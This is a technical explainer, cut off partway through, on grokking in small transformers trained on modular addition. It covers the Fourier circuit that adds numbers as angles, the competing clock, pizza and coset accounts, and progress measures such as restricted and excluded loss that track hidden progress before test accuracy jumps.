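# Hidden progress before grokking: whether the sudden jump in test accuracy was gradual all along

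## What grokking is and why it looks like a leap

Grokking is delayed generalization. A neural network fits its training examples, keeps failing on new examples through a long period of further training, and then starts to get those right within a comparatively short time. Usually, performance on training and new examples improves together, or performance on new examples levels off while the network keeps fitting the training examples. An engineer who saw a perfect score on the training examples and a chance-level score on new ones would normally diagnose overfitting, meaning that what the network learned works only on the training examples, and stop the run.

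Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on tables, many of them for modular arithmetic. Adding two numbers modulo 5 means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. A clock face works the same way with 12. The modulus is usually a prime, often 97 or 113, because division then also works for every divisor except zero. Each cell of the table holds the result for one pair of numbers. The experimenter picks some cells at random as the training set, holds back the rest as the test set, and checks whether the network can fill in the missing cells, a task that Power and colleagues compare to a Sudoku. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 4 is next to 5, so it can learn any order among the numbers only from the cells.

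*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example of why a perfect training score doesn't show that a network has learned the rule. Suppose the task is addition modulo 5, and the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A network that stored these as three unrelated facts would have no basis for answering 2 + 4, while one that computed remainders would answer 1. Both would get every training example right, so training accuracy couldn't distinguish them. Because the training and test sets are random samples of the same finite table, a difference between the sets can't explain a failure on the test set, and a network that fits only the training set does not yet compute the rule.

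In the first run that Power and colleagues present, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy, the share of training cells that the network fills in correctly, came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy, the same share for the hidden cells, barely moved until about step 100,000 and got close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. A blind guess among 97 answers is right about 1% of the time. The period when training accuracy is near 100% and test accuracy is still low is called the plateau. Zhao measures the delay by dividing the step at which test accuracy passes a chosen threshold by the step at which training accuracy passes it. For this run the ratio is on the order of 1,000.

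The climb may be less sudden than it looks, because Power and colleagues plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 is as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. By the paper's round figures, the climb in this run may have lasted up to nine times as long as all the training before it, so its lateness is more striking than its steepness. Papers on grokking often call the change a phase transition. Strictly, as Zhao cautions, a phase transition is a change that becomes sharp in some limit, for instance as the system grows, and one steep curve from one finite run cannot establish that.

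### What the usual curves register

Accuracy is a coarse measure of such a network's output. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the answer with the highest logit is its prediction. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, while the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, also depends on the gaps between the logits. The usual loss turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and equals $-\ln p_c$, where $c$ is the correct answer. Suppose three possible answers have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the second is correct. Its probability is about 0.24 and the loss is 1.41. Raising its logit to 1.9 increases the probability to 0.44 and reduces the loss to 0.81, but the prediction is still wrong, so accuracy doesn't change.

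The test loss also showed no gradual progress while test accuracy was flat. In the division run, it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, which means the network was putting less and less probability, on average, on the correct answers. Every curve an experimenter would ordinarily watch was either flat or getting worse. Grokking looks like a leap mainly because nothing in those curves indicated that test accuracy would climb to nearly 100%.

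Something inside the network must still have been changing, because a network gives the same answers as long as its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) stay fixed. It is not obvious what changed. Training uses gradient descent, which at each step finds the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and moves them slightly that way. Once the training loss is close to zero, these moves are close to zero too, but two other influences on the weights may remain. Many experimenters estimate the direction from a small random sample of the examples, called a minibatch. This method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes less computation but adds noise. Many also add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so a weight keeps its size only if the updates that lower the loss keep offsetting the shrinkage.

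Power and colleagues tried both noise and weight decay on a harder table, the composition of permutations of five objects. Noise helped the network generalize, but weight decay helped far more. It more than halved the number of training examples needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. They nevertheless conjectured that noise might carry the network to flatter solutions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. In a preliminary check, they trained many networks for a fixed number of steps, by which point about half had generalized, and found that the flatter ones tended to have higher test accuracy (a rank correlation of about −0.80 between sharpness and accuracy). This fits the conjecture, but it fits equally well with the possibility that generalizing makes networks flatter.

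### The example run

Power and colleagues chose the settings of the division run to show how late generalization can begin. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a less extreme case and analyzed how the resulting network worked. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out what computation a trained network performs by examining its weights and internal activity. Their main run, which this report calls the example run, is a convenient one to keep in mind.

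The network is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with a single layer. It takes two numbers and an equals sign and returns 113 logits, one for each possible sum modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the network has a little over 200,000 weights, more than enough to memorize 3,830 answers. They trained it with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step used the whole training set (full-batch training), so one step was also one epoch, or full pass through the data. The run lasted 40,000 epochs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000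 epochs before rising to nearly 100%. Five different random seeds gave the same pattern.

Full-batch training removes sampling noise, so the starting weights in principle determine the whole run. Weight decay is strong here. Apart from the gradient update, each AdamW step multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.999, so a weight that received no gradient from the loss would halve about every 700 epochs. Weights can therefore shrink a great deal over a plateau of several thousand epochs, even while training and test accuracy stay flat.

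According to Nanda and colleagues, the balance between two parts of the network's computation changes. The memorizing component fits individual training examples and fails on new ones. The other part is a circuit, a part of the network whose weights together carry out an identifiable computation. This one treats numbers as angles and adds the angles. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) distinguishes an algorithm, the procedure that computes the answer, from the circuit that implements it across the neurons. Two networks may run the same algorithm on differently arranged circuits.

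The delay depends heavily on the set-up. Power and colleagues found that, with 25 to 30% of the table of five-object permutations in the training set, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the training and test curves tended to stay close together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97, because larger fractions make the delay disappear. Nanda and colleagues also found that enough data closed the gap between training and test loss, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training, so the improvement can be abrupt even without a delay.

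Other changes can also shorten or remove the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated it on arithmetic tables and induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that a network whose architecture better matches the symmetries of modular addition generalizes with a much shorter delay or none. The plateau therefore depends on how easily a given network can first fit the training data by memorizing it, not just on how long modular addition takes to learn.

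### Wandering or steady movement

Two competing explanations of the plateau start from the same account. A network with far more weights than training examples can fit those examples in infinitely many ways, and the weight settings that do so form a large, connected set. Training brings the network to some point in this set early on. The explanations disagree about what then moves it to a point that also gets the test examples right.

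Beren Millidge's *Grokking Grokking* (2022) suggests that the network finds a general solution by a random walk. Training first brings the weights to a more or less random point in the set of weights that fit the training data, and that point probably generalizes badly. The gradient vanishes there, but SGD noise keeps moving the weights around the set. Some regions of the set contain general solutions, and if training lasts long enough, the walk "stumbles upon" one. If the general solutions have small weights, weight decay helps by shrinking the region the walk has to search. Millidge describes the post as mostly speculative intuition, and it contains no experiments. On this account, a network halfway through the plateau need not be any closer to generalizing than one that has just entered it.

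If grokking were a pure random walk, the weights should wander out of regions that generalize as well as into them, yet networks that have generalized rarely lose the ability. Millidge raised this problem in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) and offered two possible solutions. The first is that noise keeps knocking the weights off the set that fits the training data, and each knock carries them further in sharply curved regions. On average, they therefore drift toward flatter regions, which Millidge expects to generalize better. This drift gives the walk a direction, so it is no longer purely random. The second is that flat regions may take up so much more volume that even a walk without drift would nearly always end up in one. Kozyrev's *How to explain grokking* (2024) keeps random motion central and models grokking as Brownian motion, using ideas from thermodynamics.

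On the second reading, the network moves steadily toward the general solution throughout the plateau, but accuracy doesn't show it. Nanda and Lieberum published an early version of this work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, in August 2022. The 2023 paper explicitly contrasts its finding of continuous progress with Millidge's suggestion. It also cites *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which had argued on a different task that SGD improves steadily in a way that loss and error don't show, and does not "stumble in the dark".

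Later theoretical work may explain the steady movement. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) argues that after memorization, gradient descent in effect moves toward the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly, and proves this in the limit of infinitesimally small learning rates and weight decay. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir likewise derive a fast fitting phase followed by a slow drift toward smaller weights, also for vanishing weight decay. This drift leads to generalization only if the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorized one and the network can reach it without losing its fit to the training examples.

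Neither the random walk nor weight decay operates in every run. The example run used full-batch training, which has no sampling noise to drive a literal random walk, and Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division run. Nanda and colleagues could not get their networks to grok modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a restraint on the weights or on training that favours simpler solutions). They mention an argument by Thilak and colleagues that an anomaly in the optimizer may act as a hidden regularizer. That might reconcile the two runs, but the curves alone cannot show whether it does. Settling the question requires looking inside the network during the plateau to see whether anything that generalization depends on is already growing.

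Researchers look for hidden progress with a progress measure, a number computed from the network during training that moves before a later change in behavior and is causally tied to it. Nanda and colleagues add that it should vary more smoothly than the behavior does. The causal condition rules out quantities like the number of training steps, which also rises smoothly before every jump but doesn't explain any of them.

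If training wanders until it happens on a new solution, a long enough run could take a network to one that has little to do with its early solution, and inspecting the network along the way would give no reliable warning. If progress is steady, the later solution is already forming while the early one still determines the network's answers, and researchers can try to measure in advance how far training is taking the network.

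## The algorithm the network ends up with

Measuring progress toward a solution requires knowing what the solution is. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the final weights of the example run and concluded that the network adds numbers by adding angles.

Addition modulo 5 shows why that works. If each unit is a fifth of a full turn, or 72°, then 2 is at 144° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, and 72° is the angle for 1. The network needs no separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. Two fifths of a turn per unit also works. Then 2 and 4 are at 288° and 576°, and their sum is 864°, which is two full turns plus 144°, now the angle for 1.

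With a modulus of 113, each unit at frequency $k$ is $k/113$ of a turn, or an angle of $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ radians. Frequencies $k$ and $113-k$ differ only in the direction of rotation, so there are 56 distinct ones. The example network relied on five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called its key frequencies. The circuit that does the adding is called the Fourier circuit, after the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies.

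### From two symbols to 113 scores

The network represents a point on a circle by its coordinates, a cosine and a sine. Its first layer, the embedding, is a lookup table that replaces each symbol with 128 learned numbers. After training, these numbers contain mixtures of $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ at the key frequencies.

The middle of the network has to turn the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ into those of $a+b$. Call the two angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, so that the angle for $a+b$ is $\alpha + \beta$. Two identities from school trigonometry give the rule:

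$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \sin\alpha \cos\beta + \cos\alpha \sin\beta$$

(The paper mistakenly prints the cosine for $a$ twice in the first of these.) Each term on the right multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. Such products are awkward for a network that mostly computes weighted sums, but the network can form them in two places.

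The attention layer carries information from the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, where the network gives its answer. Each of its four heads takes a weighted average of the information at the two numbers' positions. In every head, the weight on $a$ is close to one half plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$. Because this weight depends on the inputs and multiplies information that also depends on them, the head's output can contain products. Nanda and colleagues found that two heads form products this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two heads' weights on $a$ add up to almost exactly 1 for every input, and their joint output is close to a plain sum of the two embeddings, which strengthens the waves without multiplying them.

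The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come mostly from the next layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each of its 512 neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. This cut-off, called a ReLU, bends the neuron's response, and a bent or curved function of a sum generally contains products. For example, squaring $x + y$ gives $2xy$ along with $x^2$ and $y^2$.

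The last step scores every possible answer $c$ with a third identity:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the key frequencies. For any particular $c$, the factors $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, so fixed output weights are enough. If $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so the angle $w_k(a+b-c)$ is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1. For any other $c$, the cosine is less than 1.

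### Why one frequency isn't enough

A single frequency would give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. On the frequency-14 circle, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbors, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn of 113. An answer that is wrong by 8 therefore scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The same near-tie occurs at every other frequency, but for a different error.

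The near misses fall in different places for different frequencies, so adding the waves lets them interfere. They all peak together at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. With equal weights, the values are:

| Frequency | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
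| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

(For frequency 52 at an error of 16, the paper prints −0.56, but the formula gives −0.65.) The gap between the right answer and the best wrong one grows from 0.0015 with one frequency to 2.41 with five, where the best wrong answers are those off by 16 in either direction. A gap of 10 would make the loss very small. To reach it, the network would have to multiply a single wave by about 6,500, but the five waves by only about 4, and weight decay penalizes large multipliers. The trained network weights frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times as strongly as the others, so its actual gaps differ somewhat from these.

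A few frequencies also suffice for much larger moduli. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, consider a network that adds up $m$ cosines whose frequencies someone has drawn at random. They prove that, with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ provided that

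$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, even odds and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough. Each doubling of the modulus adds less than one more. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and the lead that it guarantees in this case, 0.4, is far smaller than what the example network's five frequencies achieve. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of widely differing sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

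### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

The simplest sign of the circuit is that nearly everything in the network is periodic. Each of the 128 numbers in the embedding traces a curve as the input symbol runs from 0 to 112. When Nanda and colleagues split these curves into waves, they found appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later layers made significant use of only five. The attention weights and the neurons are periodic too. The logits, as a function of both inputs, have only twenty sizeable components, all products of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies. This evidence is only suggestive, because a network could in principle contain such waves without using them to add.

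The output weights, a linear map from 512 neurons to 113 logits, could use up to 113 independent directions. They use almost exactly ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the map's overall size. Along each of these directions, the neurons' activity is close to a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, as the identities require, and that single term explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines, with only five coefficients to fit, explains 95% of the variance among the about 1.44 million logits across all pairs of inputs.

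The circuit's neurons also divide fairly cleanly by frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from waves of a single frequency and products of two such waves explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The 44 neurons associated with frequency 14 contribute almost only waves of that frequency to the logits.

None of this shows that the network depends on these parts, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or replacing components and measuring how the loss changed. Replacing the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

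The 70% fall in loss means little because the network started at a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, where it already gave the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. Nanda and colleagues used the same reasoning when they cut a connection that bypasses the MLP. The loss nearly quadrupled, but they set this aside because the starting value was so small. The result does show that the network needs nothing outside the key frequencies. When they did the opposite, blocking the ten directions and letting everything else through, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

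The evidence is strongest at the two ends of the network, where the embedding contains waves and the logits are close to sums of cosines. It is weaker for how the middle forms the products, where 79 neurons don't meet the 85% criterion. Most of the later disagreement is about that part.

### Other runs of the same experiment

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more random seeds. Each network used the Fourier circuit with its own frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one; 40, 44 and 53 in another; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in a third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the last. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

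This variety is to be expected from the task. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns the circle for one frequency into the circle for any other, and the addition table keeps its form. No frequency is better than another, so which ones the network uses must depend on the starting weights and on how training unfolds.

The circuit also appeared in networks with two layers, with moduli 53 and 109, and with 40 to 90% of the table used for training. But in one network that trained on 80% of the pairs and used only two frequencies, the sum of cosines explained just 64% of the variance in the logits. The account fits even less well for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. Their embeddings were not sparse at all. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the networks used eight or nine key frequencies, and the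 cosines explained 71 to 74% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues point out that these networks were also slightly less accurate and may not have finished training.

### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can put numbers on circles and still combine them differently from the way Nanda and colleagues had found. They call that earlier algorithm the clock. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, and in one of them they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so attention could only add the two embeddings, not multiply them. The network still learned the task.

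Adding two points on a circle, or averaging them, gives a point inside it. For the cosine coordinate,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)\right) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

and the sine coordinate follows the same pattern. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the center whose angle is half that of the sum. Which side of the center it lies on, and how far out, depends on $a-b$. The network still has to double the angle and ignore the side. Absolute values can do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting score for answer $c$ is approximately

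$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues call it the pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. If $a$ and $b$ sit almost opposite each other, their midpoint is near the center, the factor is close to zero, and that circle gives hardly any information about the sum. Other frequencies put different pairs opposite each other, so one circle can provide information that another lacks. The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with only one circle left in its embedding, and 91.4% with three. A comparison network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to answer every pair correctly.

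The logits also fit the pizza formula better. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. They then varied how much of the learned attention a network could use. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Judged by its logits, the example run looks more like a clock, because plain cosines explain 95% of their variance. They could explain only $8/\pi^2$, or about 81%, if the logits followed the pizza formula exactly.

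In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. They examined the weighted sums in the first layer of neurons before the ReLU is applied. In most networks, each sum is close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ at the same frequency. If the two waves always have the same offset, the neurons for one frequency together represent exactly the pizza's disc. If the offsets are independent, the neurons represent a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of $a$ and $b$ separate. Neither case allows the clock, which requires products before that stage.

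The offsets nearly always matched in networks with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined the clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in one of its frequency groups, which formed a disc like the pizza's. Across 703 trained networks with one hidden layer, the distributions of offsets for the two kinds of attention were almost identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

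For the example run, this would shift some of the computation from attention to the MLP. The change may be modest, since only two of the run's heads seemed to form products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a modulus of 59 and trained on 90% of the pairs, which makes a long plateau unlikely, so their result doesn't settle what those two heads do. Part of the apparent conflict over neurons also arises because the studies fitted different quantities. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, and found products of waves. The later work fitted the summed inputs to the ReLU and found plain waves. Both findings can be true because the ReLU itself creates products.

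A more serious complication is that some networks may not use circles at all. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect validation accuracy met their criterion for circular embeddings, and the share fell to about 6 to 12% with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers in lines or in looping three-dimensional curves. But the criterion is strict. It requires each of the four main directions of the embedding to be an almost pure wave of one frequency, so an embedding that mixes two frequencies in one direction fails even if the network adds angles. The looping curves resemble Lissajous figures, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these networks for later. Three years on, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes circular structure as a robust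 regularity across studies of modular addition, so 34% probably understates how common the Fourier circuit is.

### A more general description

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a well-behaved rule for combining two elements into a third. Another example is the rearrangements of five objects, which Power and colleagues also used. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any finite group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$ and multiplies them. It then scores each answer $c$ by multiplying that product by the inverse of $c$'s matrix and adding up the diagonal of the result. The score is highest when $c$ is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the diagonal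 adds up to $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier circuit is a special case in which each frequency corresponds to a representation.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network for the 120 rearrangements, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only these two reduced the loss by 70%. The network had learned one of them by about epoch 250 and the other only around epoch 50,000. Other networks learned different representations in a different order. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks draw on a shared family of possible circuits, but which of these any one network learns is arbitrary.

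Later work has challenged that account on the same group it was developed for. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets. In modular addition, a coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder when divided by some factor of the modulus. Cosets are useful because, by the Chinese remainder theorem, a sum's remainders when divided by 7 and 13 determine the sum modulo 91. For example, if those remainders are 3 and 10, the sum modulo 91 is 10.

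A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, so McCracken and colleagues propose approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that are neighbors on the circle for one frequency. Neighbors are 8 apart at frequency 14 and 42 apart at frequency 35. A neuron responds when the sum falls somewhere in its run, and only the right answer is consistent with the neurons' responses at all the frequencies. They argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all do this. When the modulus was 66, their networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets. This account is compatible with the Fourier circuit, but it explains what the waves accomplish at a higher level, so it gives less detail about how any particular network forms them.

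### Which disagreements matter for measurement

Nanda and colleagues built two measures of hidden progress on the key frequencies. Restricted loss keeps only those frequencies in the logits, and excluded loss removes them. Both measures use the network's output, so they are mostly unaffected by disputes about the middle of the network, such as whether attention or the MLP forms the products. They are also mostly unaffected by whether waves or approximate cosets are the better description, because the logits are the same either way. Each seed has its own key frequencies, but the measures still work if the researcher identifies them separately for each run.

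The pizza's extra factor could make restricted loss overstate how well the circuit works. Restricted loss keeps only the parts of the logits that depend on $a+b$, so in a pizza network it would keep the average strength of each wave and discard the variation with $a-b$. The pizza is weakest on nearly opposite pairs, but the filter would give them the same signal as all the others. Restricted loss would still improve as the circuit grew.

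Differences in the number of frequencies are more damaging, because the method depends on the generalizing circuit occupying a few frequencies while the memorizing component is spread across all of them. Some networks receive each number as a list of zeros with a single 1 and have no trainable embedding. With one hidden layer, such networks use every available frequency, which would be all 56 for a modulus of 113, so selecting key frequencies can't separate the two components. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and they say they don't know why. Dropout networks use eight or nine frequencies, which weakens the contrast. A truly non-circular solution would remove it, since there might be no small set of frequencies to keep, and a low score would then not show how much of the solution the network had learned. For rearrangements,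 something else would have to replace frequencies, and the dispute between representations and cosets affects what that should be.

The key frequencies one finds also depend on where in the network one looks. The example network's embedding contained a sixth frequency that later layers hardly used. Zhong and colleagues found three such extra circles in their constant-attention network and suspect they are leftovers from an earlier stage of training. Nanda and colleagues avoid this problem in their other runs by reading the key frequencies from the output weights. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse*, the last layer typically becomes visibly organized before the embedding settles, so a measure based on the embedding could also date the start of the circuit later than one based on the output.

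## Measuring the circuit before accuracy moves

Once researchers know a run's key frequencies, they can measure how much of the finished circuit is already present in each checkpoint, a copy of the network saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues did this with restricted loss and excluded loss, which both filter the logits and then compute the ordinary loss from what is left.

### Two filters on the logits

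The network's logits for one possible answer, say 7, on all 113 × 113 pairs $(a, b)$ form a square grid. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of fixed patterns, each a wave in $a$ times a wave in $b$. (A constant counts as a wave of frequency zero, so some patterns vary in only one direction.) There are 12,769 patterns, as many as there are cells in the grid, so the transform loses no information. Setting a pattern's coefficient to zero removes that pattern from the network's output and leaves the others unchanged.

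To compute restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues keep the constant term and 20 other Fourier terms of the logits for each answer, and set the rest to zero. The 20 are the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies, which make up $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. They then transform back to logits and compute the loss as usual. To compute excluded loss, they instead remove the key frequencies, keep everything else, and measure the loss on the training examples.

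The filters should separate the two parts of the computation because memorized answers should not favor particular frequencies. Suppose the network raised the logit for 7 on a single memorized pair. That would be one spike on the grid, and a Fourier transform spreads a spike evenly over all frequencies. Removing 20 of the 12,769 coefficients would take away about 0.2% of its strength, and keeping only 21 would preserve about the same amount. The Fourier circuit has nearly all its strength in those few coefficients. Nanda and colleagues describe this spread as the idea behind the measure but do not prove it, and real memorized answers may be less scattered than isolated spikes.

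Excluded loss has to be measured on training examples because the memorizing component works only on them. On test examples, the loss with the circuit removed would be high throughout training.

An invented example shows how the two measures should behave. Suppose that the right answer's logit always leads each of the other 112 by 10, and that the circuit and the memorizing component each contribute part of this lead. For a lead of $g$, the loss is $\ln(1 + 112e^{-g})$. As the circuit takes over, the values on a training example are:

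| Lead from the circuit | Lead from memorization | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.005 | 2.78 | 0.04 |

The training loss doesn't change even as the network goes from mostly memorizing to mostly adding angles. As the circuit improves, restricted loss falls and excluded loss rises.

Excluded loss measures how well the rest of the network performs without the circuit. It would rise even if the memorizing component weakened and nothing replaced it, but then the training loss would rise too. A rise in excluded loss therefore shows that the key frequencies are taking over from the memorizing component only if the training loss stays flat.

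### The example run, phase by phase

Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that they computed from the weights rather than the logits. One was the sum of squared weights, which weight decay pushes down. The other was the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. For the strengths of the frequencies in a weight matrix, it is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few have nearly all the strength. If five of the 56 frequencies were equally strong and the others absent, it would be 0.91. They applied it to the embedding and to the output weights, and used all these curves to divide the run into three phases:

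| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | flat | falls suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting its training examples without the frequencies it will later use. Restricted loss stays high, so those frequencies are not yet useful on their own.

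Circuit formation takes 8,000 epochs, longer than the other two phases combined. Training and test loss both stay flat during this phase, but excluded loss rises, as in the invented example. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly over the same period, which led Nanda and colleagues to suggest that weight decay drives circuit formation.

Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the circuit has been forming for thousands of epochs. In this phase the weights shrink sharply and the network becomes much sparser in its frequencies. Nanda and colleagues take this to mean that weight decay is removing the memorizing component, which the circuit has made redundant. Their evidence is the shrinking weights and the sparsity, since excluded loss has already levelled off. The network is stable from epoch 14,000 until the run ends at epoch 40,000.

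### How gradual the growth is

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from gradual growth rather than a sudden shift, but some of their curves are more gradual than others.

The gradual account fits excluded loss best. Most of the rise in this loss comes before test accuracy jumps, and it levels off at about the time the test loss starts to fall. Nanda and colleagues also removed the five key frequencies one at a time, and describe the resulting curves as moving between memorizing and generalizing.

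Restricted loss starts to fall before test loss does, but its curve bends when grokking begins, and it keeps falling during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit has formed "well before" grokking and is complete by cleanup. But if restricted loss is still falling then, the circuit is still improving while accuracy jumps. The network's accuracy when it can use only the key frequencies also improves before ordinary test accuracy. They conclude that the network can already generalize at that point, apart from the memorized noise it has yet to remove.

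The Gini coefficient, which measures sparsity, rises slowly before test accuracy jumps, but most of its increase comes during the jump, in the cleanup phase. Someone tracking only this measure would probably have concluded that the network reorganizes at about the same time as accuracy moves.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, introduced two further measures of this kind. They trained one-layer transformers modulo 97, on addition and on many other operations. Let $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ be the cosine and sine coefficients of a weight matrix at frequency $k$, and let $K$ be the number of frequencies. The Fourier frequency density is the share of these waves that are more than half as strong as the strongest wave of their type:

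$$\mathrm{FFD} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\|\mu_k\|}{\max_i\|\mu_i\|} > 0.5\right] + \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\|\nu_k\|}{\max_j\|\nu_j\|} > 0.5\right]\right)$$

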